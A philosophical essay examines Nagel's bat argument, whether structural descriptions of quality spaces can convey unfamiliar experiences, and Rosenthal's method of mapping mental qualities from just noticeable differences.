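# Whether Structural Description Can Convey Qualities the Describer Lacks: Nagel's Bat, Quality Spaces and Machines

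## The bat, the point of view and what a description might convey

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether words can give a person any grasp of a sensation that the person has never had. Much of the present discussion goes back to Thomas Nagel's paper *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Nagel claimed that humans cannot conceive what perceiving by echolocation is like for a bat, however much they learn about the bat's brain and behaviour. Some replies start from the relations among sensations. For example, orange resembles red more than it resembles blue, and a speaker can explain this to someone who has never seen a colour. If these relations fix what a sensation is, a full enough account of them might convey the sensation itself, and zoologists might describe a bat's sensations without ever having one.

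Nagel himself used the bat in a paper on the mind-body problem, the question of how mental events relate to physical events in the brain. He was arguing against reductionism, the view that mental phenomena are nothing more than physical or functional ones. Reductionists liked to argue from scientific precedent: water turned out to be H2O and the gene turned out to be DNA, so pain should turn out to be some process in the brain. Nagel answered that these precedents lack the feature that makes the mental case hard, the subjective side of experience. In the preface to a reissue, *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024), he calls the point about the bat "just a subsidiary step" in that argument. He concluded that nobody yet has a conception of how physicalism, the thesis that mental events are physical events, could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false. The preface also says that science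 has to widen its ideas to take in consciousness, correcting readers who thought he had put consciousness beyond science altogether.

A physicalist may grant that no human will ever conceive a bat's experience and still hold that the experience is a process in the bat's brain. The dispute over descriptions is about whether humans can conceive the bat's experience, so it would remain even if everyone agreed about reduction.

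Most bats perceive by echolocation, or sonar. A bat emits rapid, high-pitched cries, and its brain compares each cry with its echo. From this the bat can tell an object's distance, size, shape, motion and texture. Nagel says it can do this about as precisely as humans can by sight. Humans have a trace of the ability. Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael S. Gordon demonstrate it in *Human Echolocation* by asking the reader to hold up a book, read aloud, then pull the book away, keep talking and listen for the empty space. Nagel chose bats over wasps and flounders because bats are mammals, and many people doubt that wasps and flounders have any experience at all. He says the problem also exists between people, since the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth is not accessible to him. But bat sonar works like no human sense, which makes the problem much more vivid.

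### "What it is like" and mental quality

Nagel holds that a creature is conscious just in case there is "something it is like" to be it, and he stresses that this means something it is like for the creature itself. He explained in a footnote that the phrase concerns how things are for the subject, not what they resemble. It therefore differs from the comparative use of "What is it like?", as when someone asks what rabbit tastes like and hears that it tastes like chicken. Jonathan Farrell (2016), in *'What it is Like' Talk is not Technical Talk*, illustrates the difference with zombies, imagined beings that match humans in every respect except that they have no experience. Philosophers say that there is nothing it is like to be a zombie. If that sentence were about similarity, it would be plainly false, since humans are extremely similar to zombies.

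Jonathan Farrell also found the phrase "what it is like" in use well before 1974. Bertrand Russell wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1926 that people know what it is like to see a star, but know only the abstract mathematical relations of the events that make up the starlight on its way to the eye. Farrell argues that the phrase is everyday English, and that philosophers neither coined it nor gave it a special meaning. Others, including David Lewis, have treated it as a technical term.

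A related notion is that of a mental quality. When a person looks from a ripe tomato to a lime, their perceptual state changes, and a mental quality is the property of that state that differs between seeing red and seeing green. Many philosophers use the broader term *qualia*. Ned Block's definition of qualia includes the way a pain feels and even the experiential properties of thoughts and desires. P. M. S. Hacker, in *Is there anything it is like to be a bat?*, quotes that definition in order to reject it, and calls qualia "figments of the philosophical imagination". The narrower definition of a mental quality will not satisfy Hacker, but it assumes less. It identifies a property by a contrast that anyone with normal colour vision can draw, and leaves open whether the property is physical, consists in relations, or is something else.

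### Point of view, subjective facts and objective facts

A point of view, in Nagel's use, amounts to the set of kinds of experience that a creature can have. It is a type that many individuals can share. People with normal colour vision share a point of view with respect to colour, so one of them can know, and say, what quality another's experience has when she looks at a tomato. Nagel's worry concerns creatures of different types, so it differs from the old worry that nobody can ever know what goes on in another mind. The difference of type also comes in degrees, and a partly shared point of view would give a rough conception of the other creature's experience. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks or tapping a cane, and Nagel allows that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine the much finer sonar of a bat.

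Nagel uses this notion to sort facts by who can understand them. A creature can understand a subjective fact only from certain points of view, but an objective fact from any. He uses lightning to show how people reach an objective fact from a subjective starting point. A Martian scientist without sight would never understand the human concept of lightning, which people form from the look of the flash, or the place that lightning has in the world as humans see it. But the Martian could use other means to investigate the electrical discharge, which is the same thing that humans see. The human concept begins with a visual appearance but refers to something outside the viewer, so an investigator can give up the appearance and still be thinking about lightning.

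Nagel treats objectivity as a direction in which understanding can move, without committing himself on whether it has an end point. An account of lightning becomes more objective the less it depends on how lightning affects human senses. Physics likewise came to describe sound as a wave in air or another medium, and it lost nothing by leaving out how sound is heard. The same procedure no longer seems to make sense when applied to the experience of *seeing* lightning, because the appearance is now the thing under study, and an investigator who leaves it out has changed the subject. Nagel bases his argument against the usual models of reduction on this contrast.

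The word "objective" is also commonly used for whatever different observers can check reliably, though "publicly testable" is a clearer name for that. If ten sighted observers agree every time that a certain woman is seeing red, it is publicly testable that she is. But if only sighted people can understand what the ten are agreeing about, the fact is still subjective in Nagel's sense. Nagel himself grants that facts about experience are perfectly objective in one sense, because one person can know the quality of another's experience if the two are similar enough.

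### Structural description

A structural description gives only the relations among items, such as which resembles which, in what order they come and along how many dimensions they vary. Take the statement that orange lies between red and yellow. It amounts to two comparisons: orange is more like red than yellow is, and orange is more like yellow than red is. With *d* for the degree of difference between two colours,

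*d*(red, orange) < *d*(red, yellow) and *d*(orange, yellow) < *d*(red, yellow).

Neither inequality mentions how a colour looks. If A, B and C replace the colour names, a listener who has never seen anything can still follow the statement, remember it and draw inferences from it. But two inequalities do little to identify a quality, since a middle note stands in the same relation to a slightly lower note and a slightly higher one. Defenders of quality spaces, which are maps that place each quality according to its resemblances and differences, answer that a whole map contains far more relations, and that the full set fixes the quality.

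A listener who has already seen red and yellow learns more from "Orange lies between red and yellow" than one who has not. For that listener, red and yellow are reference qualities, familiar qualities that a speaker can use to describe an unfamiliar one. John Locke illustrates the point with a rainbow in *An essay concerning human understanding*. Someone who knows all the colours but has never seen a rainbow can learn what the word means from a description of its figure, size and position and the order of its colours. The same definition, however exact, would never make a blind man understand it. The taste of pineapple is an intermediate case. Someone told that it resembles certain familiar tastes can get some way towards it, though according to Locke the idea they form will still be very different from the true taste.

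In Locke's best-known case, a studious blind man worked hard to understand colours from books and his friends' explanations, then boasted that he now understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke uses the story to argue that words alone cannot give anyone a simple idea, his term for an idea with no parts. His first reason is that a definition uses several terms for several ideas, which together cannot represent an idea with no parts. This does not rule out structural description, because a quality without parts can still be more or less similar to other qualities. His second reason is that words can only call up ideas the hearer already has. If that is right, it counts against every attempt to describe a wholly unfamiliar quality, structural or not. Nagel also thought such analogies were of little use, but he suggested that structural features of perception might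 be more open to objective description, "even though something would be left out".

### Three things a description might convey

Suppose a zoologist describes a bat's sonar to a human audience, or a sighted woman describes orange to a friend blind from birth. The listener might get three kinds of things from the description, and much apparent disagreement about bats comes from confusing them.

The listener might learn that a quality exists. The audience comes to believe that there is something the bat's sonar is like for the bat, and the blind friend comes to believe that seeing an orange differs in some respect from seeing a lemon. Nagel thinks people can know this much without any conception of the quality itself. He imagines Martians who try to conceive of human experience, fail, and conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human. Humans know that this conclusion would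 be wrong, and they are in the same position towards bats as the Martians are towards humans.

The listener might also learn how the quality relates to others. Structural description can certainly convey some of these relations, since the blind friend can learn that orange lies between red and yellow. For bats, Nagel allows a "schematic conception" in which sonar is a form of three-dimensional forward perception. Colin McGinn, in *Bat Science*, says humans have at best "functional, structural, skeletal, abstract knowledge" of the bat's mind, which he thinks is not comparable to their knowledge of the human mind.

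The sighted woman knows what having the quality is like because she has looked at oranges. Philosophers disagree about whether a description could ever convey this. Nagel thinks there is a remainder, something a listener would still lack even with the complete structural description of a quality. A defender of quality spaces replies that to know all the relations is to know the quality, so there is nothing further to convey. Hacker would presumably call the supposed remainder another philosophical figment.

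A listener may be sure that bats have sonar experience without knowing any of its structural relations. A description of such relations could also be accurate where there is no experience at all, if Nagel is right that one could ascribe a full set of functional states to a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing. Nagel adds in a footnote that such robots may be impossible, but that nobody could discover this merely by analysing the concept of experience.

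### An earlier bat

B. A. Farrell asked what it is like to be a bat before Nagel did, in his 1950 paper "Experience" in the journal *Mind*. In 1971 Timothy Sprigge proposed that the essential condition of consciousness is that there is something it is like to be the creature. Nagel acknowledges both in the reissue and explains that when he wrote his own paper he had not read Sprigge and had forgotten Farrell.

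B. A. Farrell did not think that the question made any difficulty for materialism. Nazım Gökel (2020) sets out Farrell's reasoning in *Nagel'ın Düşüncesinin Öncüleri* ("Precursors of Nagel's Thought"). Farrell imagines a Martian with a sense something like radio, and supposes that human scientists know all of its actual and possible responses. It still seems sensible to wonder what it is like to be the Martian, just as one might wonder what it is like to be an opium smoker or to hear as a bat does. Farrell finds the parallel with opium misleading. A person can take up opium and then know at first hand what others know from reports. But there can be no reports of the Martian's supposed inner experience, because those who believe in it say that nobody could possibly describe it. "First hand" then has no second-hand knowledge to contrast with and loses its ordinary meaning, so Farrell concludes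 that the scientists have missed nothing.

The argument works only if the experience is wholly beyond description. If a structural description can convey even part of what the Martian's experience is like, then there is second-hand knowledge of it to contrast with first-hand knowledge, and Farrell would need another reason for saying that the scientists have missed nothing.

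## Nagel's argument, premise by premise

Nagel does not hold that the bat's experience is wholly beyond description. He holds that humans can form a schematic conception of it and nothing better. He argues for this limit in a few pages of running prose, and states some of the steps after the conclusion they support. In logical order, the argument goes like this:

1. Bats have experience, so there is something it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar.
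2. People can imagine only with material that their own experience supplies.
3. Sonar does not work like any human sense, and there is no reason to suppose that it feels like anything humans can experience or imagine.
4. Nobody can get from human experience to the bat's by adding to it, subtracting from it, modifying it, or combining these changes.
5. One creature can ascribe an experience to another, and understand the ascription, only if it is similar enough to take up the other's point of view.
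6. So humans can form only a schematic conception of what sonar is like for a bat.

The premises about imagination (2 to 4) lead to the conclusion without premise 5, which is more general and would apply to any two creatures that differ enough. Nagel reaches the conclusion about bats before he states premise 5, which he generalises from bats and Martians. Sundström (2002), in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, describes this generalisation as only a small step. But because premise 5 is generalised partly from bats, it cannot also be independent evidence about them, so it needs other support if the premises about imagination fail.

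### Whether bats have experience

Nagel assumes without argument that bats have experience. He says this is no more in doubt than that mice, pigeons or whales have it, although he mentions "extremists" who deny experience to every mammal except humans. The assumption has become safer since 1974. Birch (2025) writes in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that the idea that all vertebrates and many invertebrates have conscious experiences is now less controversial among scientists, and he doubts that it was ever very controversial in the rest of society.

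However, the argument specifically requires that the bat's *sonar* is conscious. Kinship with other mammals is good evidence that a bat feels pain and hunger, because other mammals feel them too, but it is weaker evidence about a sense that most mammals lack. Human bodies also use some sensory information without any experience of it, as when the pupils narrow in bright light. A bat might conceivably steer by echoes without experiencing them.

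Nagel's best reason for thinking that bats have experiences through sonar is that it is their main way of perceiving the world. It would be odd if an animal had experiences but none through its main sense. This argument from analogy is reasonable, but it cannot be conclusive for Nagel, since he thinks a robot could have all the functional states of a perceiver and experience nothing.

### Imagination and its materials

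Nagel states the premise about imagination in one sentence and does not defend it there. The best support for it is in a long footnote on a different subject, where he distinguishes three ways of imagining. A person imagines something *perceptually* by putting herself in a conscious state like the one she would be in if she perceived it. She imagines something *sympathetically* by putting herself in a conscious state that resembles the thing itself, which works only for mental states. For example, she might imagine a headache by summoning up a faint version of one. Nagel also mentions *symbolic* imagination but declines to explain how it works.

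The premise follows easily for sympathetic imagination. If humans cannot get into any state that resembles the bat's sonar experience, they cannot imagine that experience sympathetically. The same reasoning does not apply to symbolic imagination. A mathematician can reason about a ten-dimensional space without picturing it, and people would presumably understand a structural description of sonar in a similar way. So even if Nagel is right about sympathetic imagination, he has not shown that people's own experience limits every way of thinking about an experience.

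Nagel argues that because sonar operates unlike any human sense, there is "no reason to suppose" that it is subjectively like anything humans can experience. Strictly, this means only that nobody has evidence of a likeness. But he goes on to conclude that humans cannot conceive the specific character of the bat's experience, and that conclusion requires sonar to actually feel unlike anything humans can experience. If sonar felt much like sight, humans would already have the material to imagine it, and they might imagine it correctly without ever finding out that they had.

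It is also unclear which similarities matter. Nagel compares the senses by their operation, but he also grants that bats learn much the same things about an object from sonar as humans learn from sight. Sonar would feel something like sight if the feel of a sense depends on the information it provides, and it might feel something like hearing if the feel depends on the organ, since bats detect the echoes with their ears. Nagel does not say why neither similarity would make the experiences similar. Human echolocators, whom he mentions in a footnote, make it harder still to say that sonar resembles no human sense.

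Nagel then tries to imagine being a bat. He pictures himself with webbing on his arms, flying at dusk and catching insects in his mouth. In this scene he sees poorly, finds his way by reflected sound, and spends the day hanging upside down in an attic. He says he learns from this only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, but he wants to know what it is like for a *bat* to be a bat. He doubts that it even makes sense to suppose he could have a bat's nervous system. Even if he could gradually turn into a bat, he says, nothing in his present make-up would let him imagine what the later stages would be like.

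The example shows how little the exercise achieves, but premise 4 is ambiguous because "modifying" can be read broadly or narrowly. If it covers any change to a person's experience, and the gradual transformation makes sense, then the premise is false, because that transformation is a series of modifications that ends in the bat's experience. Nagel must therefore mean changes that a person can make in imagination, using familiar material. On that reading the premise is plausible, but it only restates what follows from the previous two premises.

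People can imagine some experiences they have never had. Someone who has drunk weak coffee and strong coffee can imagine a strength in between. Nagel's argument therefore requires sonar to lie outside the range that human experience covers, and for this he relies on the claim that sonar is subjectively unlike any human sense. This part of the argument depends mostly on that claim, which has the least support.

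### Similarity and points of view

Premise 5 does not mention imagination. Nagel says that even to ascribe an experience correctly, someone must be similar enough to its subject to understand the ascription "in the first person as well as in the third". Sundström's general version is that for every type of experience, there are actual or possible organisms so different from the one having it that they could not understand what that experience is like.

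Nagel says that the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth has a subjective character he cannot access, and that this person presumably cannot access his. Each can still believe that the other's experience has a subjective character. The example is useful because it shows that two subjects can be too different for such access even when they belong to the same species.

It also raises a difficulty, because Nagel has touch, taste and smell just as a deaf-blind person does, so one might expect him to reach the other's experience by subtraction, closing his eyes and stopping his ears. Perhaps this fails because a sighted person with closed eyes still sees darkness, while someone who has never seen anything may not. A person who has always relied on touch may also feel things differently. Nagel does not offer these reasons, but something like them must be true if subtraction fails even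 between two humans. The two people still share a great deal, including warmth, hunger and the taste of bread, so the experience of each can only be partly closed to the other.

Nagel accepts that similarity comes in degrees, both between people and between species. David Rosenthal, in "Reductionism and Knowledge" (1983), objected that the distinction between subjective and objective then does not hold up. One can spell out the objection as follows. If a fact is subjective in Nagel's sense, there should be a line between the creatures that can understand it and those that cannot. No two people have exactly the same senses, yet Nagel says that one person can know the quality of another's experience, so small differences do not prevent understanding. If larger differences only make the understanding rougher, there is nowhere to draw the line, and calling a fact subjective would mean only that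 some creatures find it harder to understand than others do.

Nagel could reply that a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, like the one between day and night. He already treats objectivity as a matter of degree, and he could restate his conclusion the same way, to say that bats are very different from humans with respect to sonar, so a human conception of bat sonar will be very rough.

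But the complaint still weakens Nagel's position. If conceptions range from rough to full, one has to ask how full a human's conception of sonar experience could become, and by what means. The premises do not settle this, and they do not rule out that a conception that is schematic now could become much more detailed. Similarity can also be judged for one kind of experience at a time. A human and a bat may be quite similar with respect to fear and very different with respect to sonar. Even within sonar they may be similar in some respects, since both perceive a three-dimensional world with near and far things in it.

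### What the Martians establish

Nagel's example of Martians who cannot conceive of human experience either supports his conclusion or assumes it, depending on which conclusion is meant. He uses it to answer someone who denies that there could be facts whose exact nature people cannot conceive, and who reasons that if nobody can form a conception of the bat's experience, that experience has no precise character. Martians who reasoned the same way about humans would be wrong. Slides for a philosophy course on MIT OpenCourseWare also present the example as blocking the inference from "we cannot imagine it" to "it has no subjective character".

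The example serves this purpose well. It requires only that the Martians *could* fail to conceive of human experience while humans went on having it, and Nagel claims only that the structure of their minds might make success impossible. If they did fail, they could not infer from their failure whether human experience has a specific character.

However, the Martians do not support the claim that very different creatures cannot conceive of each other's experience, because Nagel stipulates that they fail. Someone who believes that a full structural description conveys a quality could deny that Martians who had one would fail. Nagel's Martians do not have one. He imagines them ascribing to humans only very general types of state, perhaps perception and appetite, so it is not surprising that they have no conception of how a lime looks.

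Nazım Gökel (2021), in *Nagel'ın Epistemik-Erişimsizlik Simetrisi Varsayımı Üzerine* ("On Nagel's Assumption of the Symmetry of Epistemic-Inaccessibility"), argues that Nagel assumes the barrier to understanding between two kinds of creature runs in both directions, and that it need not. Nagel himself allows that there may be beings who can understand things that humans cannot. Gökel asks why one of these beings could not understand the human and Martian points of view without turning into a human or a Martian. If such a being is conceivable, the facts that Nagel calls subjective may be less subjective than he thought.

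The objection bears on premise 5 but not on the modest use of the Martians, which needs no symmetry. Nagel could answer that a being able to have human experiences as well as its own just has a wider point of view, and so is similar enough to humans. A being that *cannot* have human experiences but understands them anyway is a harder case for him, because premise 5 rules it out. Gökel shows that Nagel has not excluded such a being, but not that one could exist.

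### Facts beyond human concepts

Nagel uses the bat to argue more generally that some facts lie beyond the reach of human concepts. He first notes that humans may never form the concepts for certain facts because they run out of time. Transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, would still have existed if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them. Nagel then suggests that humans may be unable to represent some facts even if the species lasts for ever, because the human mind cannot use the right kind of concepts.

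The example of Cantor supports only the claim that humanity might run out of time to grasp some facts. Humans could form the concept of a transfinite number, since Cantor did. Showing that some facts are permanently out of reach requires a case where the structure of the mind sets the limit, and the bat is the only such case Nagel describes in any detail. The claim that such facts exist therefore depends on the argument about the bat and cannot support it.

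Nagel concludes that no statement in a human language could express certain facts. Humans can still refer to such facts, for instance with the phrase "what sonar is like for a bat". Nagel claims that people can recognise that such a fact exists without being able to state or comprehend it. A structural description complicates this, since it might state part of the fact and leave out the rest. For example, if sonar experience varies along a certain number of dimensions, a human can say how many.

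Some philosophers doubt that there are special subjective facts of this sort. Hoerl (2015), in *Writing on the Page of Consciousness*, points out that the idea is in tension with Nagel's later book *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where Nagel says that objectivity is a method of understanding and belongs primarily to beliefs and attitudes. If that is right, "subjective" may also apply primarily to ways of understanding. Humans might then lack one way of understanding a fact about the bat but be able to reach the same fact by another route. Hoerl still thinks that Nagel commits himself to subjective facts, and he finds the idea deeply problematic.

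### An objective phenomenology

Nagel ends the paper with a proposal he calls speculative. At present, he says, people can think about the character of an experience only by imagining the point of view of the one who has it. He regards this as a challenge to devise a new method, an *objective phenomenology* that does not depend on empathy or imagination. Its goal would be to describe experiences, at least in part, in a form that beings incapable of having them could understand.

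Describing the sonar experiences of bats would eventually require such a method, but Nagel thinks the work could begin with humans. One might try to develop concepts for explaining to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He expects that one would "reach a blank wall eventually", but only after expressing far more than anyone can now, and far more precisely. He thinks describing the structure of perception is more promising than comparing scarlet with the sound of a trumpet, though a structural description would still leave something out. Andrew Y. Lee has since developed the proposal.

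Nagel hopes for other benefits too. People may miss something about their own experiences because they are so close to them and describe them so easily. Concepts that aren't learned from the first person might give them a kind of understanding they now lack. An aspect of experience described objectively would also be a better candidate for a physical explanation, because the explanation would have something definite to explain.

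The proposal is in tension with premise 5. If understanding an ascription of experience requires taking up the subject's point of view, no method could explain sight, even in part, to someone who has never seen. Nagel avoids a contradiction by treating premise 5 as provisional. He ends the footnote defending it by saying that this is how things seem "in our present state of understanding". Read this way, premise 5 describes the limits of the concepts people have so far, and new concepts might change those limits.

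Nagel does not argue that an objective phenomenology would leave something out. He says that it would "presumably" not capture everything, and the blank wall is a prediction. The premises about imagination cannot establish the claim, because they show at most how far a person gets by imagining, and the new method is supposed to work without imagination. Premise 5 would establish it if it held permanently, but Nagel has made it provisional. So a defender of quality spaces can accept nearly everything Nagel says about the bat and still deny that a complete structural description leaves anything out. That would not refute Nagel, who could fairly ask her to show that the relations exhaust the quality.

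### What Nagel said in 2024

Fifty years later, Nagel described his result in two ways that look hard to reconcile. In the preface to the reissue, he writes that people "didn't and couldn't know" what the experience was like for the bat. The same year, he replied in the journal *Animal Sentience* to Carolyn Ristau, the biographer of the zoologist Donald Griffin, who co-discovered bat sonar. Ristau's *Précis of: "Birds, Bats and Minds"* (2024) lists Nagel's assertions about "inaccessible" science among the inhibiting assumptions that Griffin considered. Nagel answers that she seriously misrepresents him as holding that humans can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat.

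The two statements are consistent, because people could still know something about the bat's experience even if they cannot know everything about it. In the reply, Nagel still says that biological differences limit full knowledge, which fits the schematic conception of 1974.

The preface differs in wording from the original paper. In a 1974 footnote, Nagel wrote that his point was that people cannot even form a conception of what it is like to be a bat without taking up the bat's point of view, not that they cannot know what it is like. But he added that the same holds all the more for knowing, since nobody can know what an experience is like without some conception of it. The preface therefore states only a consequence of the earlier claim. A reader who has only the preface might think that better evidence would reveal what it is like to be a bat, whereas the difficulty in 1974 was that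 people would not understand the answer if they had it.

More surprisingly, Nagel says in his reply to Ristau that what Griffin and others have discovered about the experiences of bats and other creatures is "precisely of the kind" he envisioned when he proposed an objective phenomenology. In 1974 he had said that people were completely unequipped for such work and would need new concepts and a new method. He also says in the 2024 preface that a physiological or behavioural description could not fully capture the mind of the bat.

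To make these claims consistent, Nagel has to read the zoologists' findings as descriptions of the bat's experience, inferred from its behaviour and physiology. Whether or not the findings support that reading, he clearly regards objective phenomenology as something scientists have begun to do. His account of Griffin's career also differs from Ristau's. He says the long conversations he had with Griffin while visiting Rockefeller University in 1973–1974 persuaded Griffin that animal consciousness was an important and neglected subject, and led to Griffin's book *The Question of Animal Awareness*.

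### What the argument does not claim

The conclusion about the bat does not by itself count against physicalism. Sundström shows this with Nagel's own example of lightning, in which a sightless Martian never understands how lightning looks to humans but can still understand it as an electrical discharge. So failure to understand another creature's perspective is compatible with a successful reduction. To show that there is an obstacle to reducing *experience*, Nagel needs the further premise that what an experience is like is essential to it, whereas the look of lightning is not essential to lightning. This premise has nothing to do with differences between species. Sundström thinks physicalists can answer the claim about species fairly well but have less convincing replies to the premise that every experience is essentially like something.

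Hoerl makes a related point about the phrase "point of view", which can mean either one individual's outlook or a type of outlook that many individuals share. The bat argument uses it in the second sense. But even if every creature had exactly the same senses, each experience would still belong to a particular subject. According to Hoerl, that is what makes experience subjective, and readers can lose sight of it when they concentrate on how much species differ. If he is right, the bat is a good example for asking what one kind of creature can learn about another, but it does little to explain what consciousness is.

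Nagel says it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false. Frank Jackson did argue for that conclusion, using the story of Mary, a scientist who knows everything physical about colour vision but has never seen a colour. Nagel compares physicalism to the statement that matter is energy, as heard by a philosopher before Socrates, who could have understood the word "is" and still had no idea how the statement could be true.

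Nagel adds that someone can have evidence that a claim is true without understanding it. Suppose a person who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, then opens the safe weeks later and finds a butterfly. He has reason to believe that the butterfly is or was the caterpillar, but no idea in what sense this might be so. Nagel thought people might be in this position about physicalism, and that there was some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes.

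Tümkaya (2021), in *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism*, reads Nagel as an unusual kind of physicalist. In 1965, Nagel wrote that physicalism repelled him although he was persuaded of its truth. In 1970, he predicted that commonsense psychology, with its beliefs and desires, would not survive intact after another century of research on the nervous system. Tümkaya concludes that objective phenomenology was meant to replace these everyday concepts with better ones, so that people could understand how physicalism is true.

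This reading fits the Nagel of 1974 reasonably well, and it explains why he ended a paper on reduction with a proposal about description. But Tümkaya also holds that Nagel's attitude did not change substantially over the next half-century, which the 2024 preface makes hard to believe. In it, Nagel counts himself among those who think the reality of consciousness makes the physical sciences an incomplete description of the natural order.

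## How a quality space is built from discrimination

Nagel thought that an objective phenomenology would have most success with the structure of perception, but he gave no procedure for finding that structure. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, proposes one that does not require asking anyone what an experience is like. A researcher maps the stimuli that a perceiver can distinguish, then infers a matching map of the perceiver's mental qualities.

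The proposal depends on a link between qualities and perception. A shopper can pick out the ripe tomatoes because seeing a ripe one differs in quality from seeing a green one. Rosenthal concludes that a mental quality has both a *perceptual role* (what it contributes to detecting and distinguishing things) and a *subjective appearance* (how it seems to the perceiver). An experimenter can study the perceptual role because she controls the stimuli and can repeat them.

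### Just noticeable differences

Two stimuli are one JND apart for a person if he can tell them apart but could not do so if they were physically any closer. His answers vary from trial to trial, so the experimenter presents the same pair many times and counts them as distinguishable if the person indicates a difference often enough, with the threshold set at 50 per cent or higher. He need not describe the difference or even notice it consciously, as long as he responds differently to the two stimuli, for example by guessing right more often than chance.

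To build a map, the experimenter picks any stimulus, such as a green patch, and changes it by the smallest physical amount that the person can detect. The experimenter then changes the new patch in the same way, and so on. A patch can become bluer, paler or darker, so the chain of just-noticeable differences (JNDs) branches in several directions. Some branches end at an edge of the map because the next change produces something the person cannot perceive, such as a tone too high for him to hear. The complete map contains every stimulus of that kind that he can distinguish, each placed next to the ones he can only just tell from it.

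Rosenthal thinks the method works for every kind of perceptible stimulus, including textures, tastes and whatever causes pain. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014) apply it to smell in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*. They chose smell as a test because it is in some respects more complex than vision.

Each map describes one person at one time, since people differ in how finely they discriminate and nobody's ability stays constant. Rosenthal accepts that people's mental qualities must then vary slightly too. He also accepts Nelson Goodman's finding that one sample can be one JND from another while the second is not one JND from the first. He sees this as an irregularity of the kind any very fine measurement produces, which researchers have standard ways to correct. He does not assume, as nineteenth-century psychophysicists did, that a law fixes the physical size of a JND. He also does not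 expect anyone to build a whole map this way, because it would take far too long. The procedure is meant to explain what makes each quality the one it is, and researchers can use shortcuts in practice.

### Three stimuli and the number of dimensions

A small example shows how a map gets its shape. Let *d* be the number of JNDs in the shortest chain between two stimuli, and suppose that

*d*(A, B) = 4 and *d*(B, C) = 3.

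If *d*(A, C) = 7, the three stimuli fit on a line with B between A and C, so one dimension is enough. If *d*(A, C) = 5, they do not fit on a line, because there the distance from A to C could only be 4 + 3 = 7, or 4 − 3 = 1 if A and C lay on the same side of B. The map then needs a second dimension. With B at (0, 0), A at (4, 0) and C at (0, 3), the distance from A to C is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

The three stimuli might be tones, with A differing from B only in pitch and C differing from B only in loudness. The listener has only told tones apart, yet the experimenter can infer from the numbers that the tones vary for the listener in more than one way. The experimenter has to find the shortest chain, however. If she never changed pitch and loudness in the same step, she would count 7 steps from A to C and might wrongly conclude that one dimension was enough.

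Three stimuli never need more than two dimensions, but a fourth may require another. Four stimuli that are all equally far apart have to sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, which does not fit on a flat surface. Three stimuli separated by distances of 4, 3 and 5 would also fit on a closed loop of 12 JNDs. Hues form a loop because the purples lead from blue back to red. One number is enough to give a position on a loop, although drawing the loop takes a plane. To tell a loop from a filled plane, the experimenter has to look for stimuli in the middle, and with colours she would find the greys there.

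The shape of a map therefore depends on which stimuli the experimenter includes. Austen Clark notes in *A Theory of Sentience* (2000) that coloured lights in a laboratory vary in three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. None of these lights looks brown, because a thing looks brown only against a brighter surround. Gloss, shadow and transparency need still more dimensions.

### From a map of stimuli to a map of qualities

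If two stimuli produced the same mental quality, a perceiver could not tell them apart by perceiving them. So any two stimuli she can distinguish must produce different qualities, and Rosenthal infers that a map of the stimuli is also a map of her qualities. The quality of seeing red is whichever property of her visual states has the place corresponding to red's place among the colours she can distinguish. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, point out that the match is not one-to-one if the stimuli are described in purely physical terms. Some physically different stimuli, which colour scientists call metamers, look exactly alike, so they share one place and one quality.

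A sensory state comes between the stimulus and the response, and Clark argues that if it loses the difference between two stimuli, nothing later in the process can reliably recover that difference. The qualities must therefore vary in at least as many ways as the discriminations require, but they might vary in more. Clark rules out the extra variation only on grounds of parsimony. Rosenthal makes the stronger claim that the map is complete, because discrimination will capture any difference that a person could notice in her own experience.

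Colour science offers some support for this kind of reasoning. In 1801 Thomas Young knew that people could match any coloured light by mixing three others, and he inferred that the eye has at least three kinds of colour receptor, and probably no more. Scientists now identify these with the three kinds of cone in the retina. But the matches did not show which three variables the nervous system uses. According to the leading theory when Clark wrote, it registers colour on three scales, red to green, yellow to blue, and white to black. So a researcher may learn how many dimensions there are and still be wrong about what they are.

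The inference is more disputable when people discriminate stimuli without being aware of them. An opponent could say that unconscious discrimination involves only brain processes and no qualities. Rosenthal replies that the same processes could then explain conscious discrimination too, which would leave conscious qualities with no role. But the two kinds of discrimination might work differently. *Qualities and Consciousness* (Rosenthal 2023) cites an experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues in which a coloured stimulus that participants did not consciously see still affected how they processed a visible one, provided the two matched in surface colour. This shows that people can register colour unconsciously, but it is evidence of an unconscious *quality* only for someone who already accepts that a quality is whatever property of a perceptual state enables discrimination.

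### Telling the senses apart

Some philosophers have argued that nobody can say what separates sight from hearing without mentioning what seeing and hearing are like. Rosenthal answers that two qualities belong to the same sense if and only if a "JND bridge" connects them, meaning a series of qualities in which each is one JND from the next. A long series of small steps leads from red to blue, but no series leads from red to the sound of a trumpet. This is because two stimuli are one JND apart only if a slightly smaller physical difference would make them indistinguishable, and no adjustment of a light will make it indistinguishable from a sound. Rosenthal says the criterion needs some refinement to deal with odd experimental findings.

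Rosenthal applies the method separately to size, shape and location in each sense. On this view, a person has one set of qualities for where things look to be and another for where they sound to be, and learns early in life how the two correspond. Clark denies that perceived location is a quality at all, since the same tone can come from the left or the right. Rosenthal thinks this shows only that location is distinct from pitch, timbre and loudness, and listeners can discriminate locations. If he is right, a bat has qualities of distance specific to its sonar, and the human idea of "three-dimensional forward perception" describes how those qualities are arranged.

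### Animals that cannot speak

An animal cannot say that orange is more like red than like green. But a trainer can find the smallest difference an animal can detect by rewarding one response when two stimuli are the same and another when they differ, then reducing the difference until the animal fails. Rosenthal considers this a major advantage of just noticeable differences (JNDs), because he doubts that anyone can establish similarity judgements for creatures without language.

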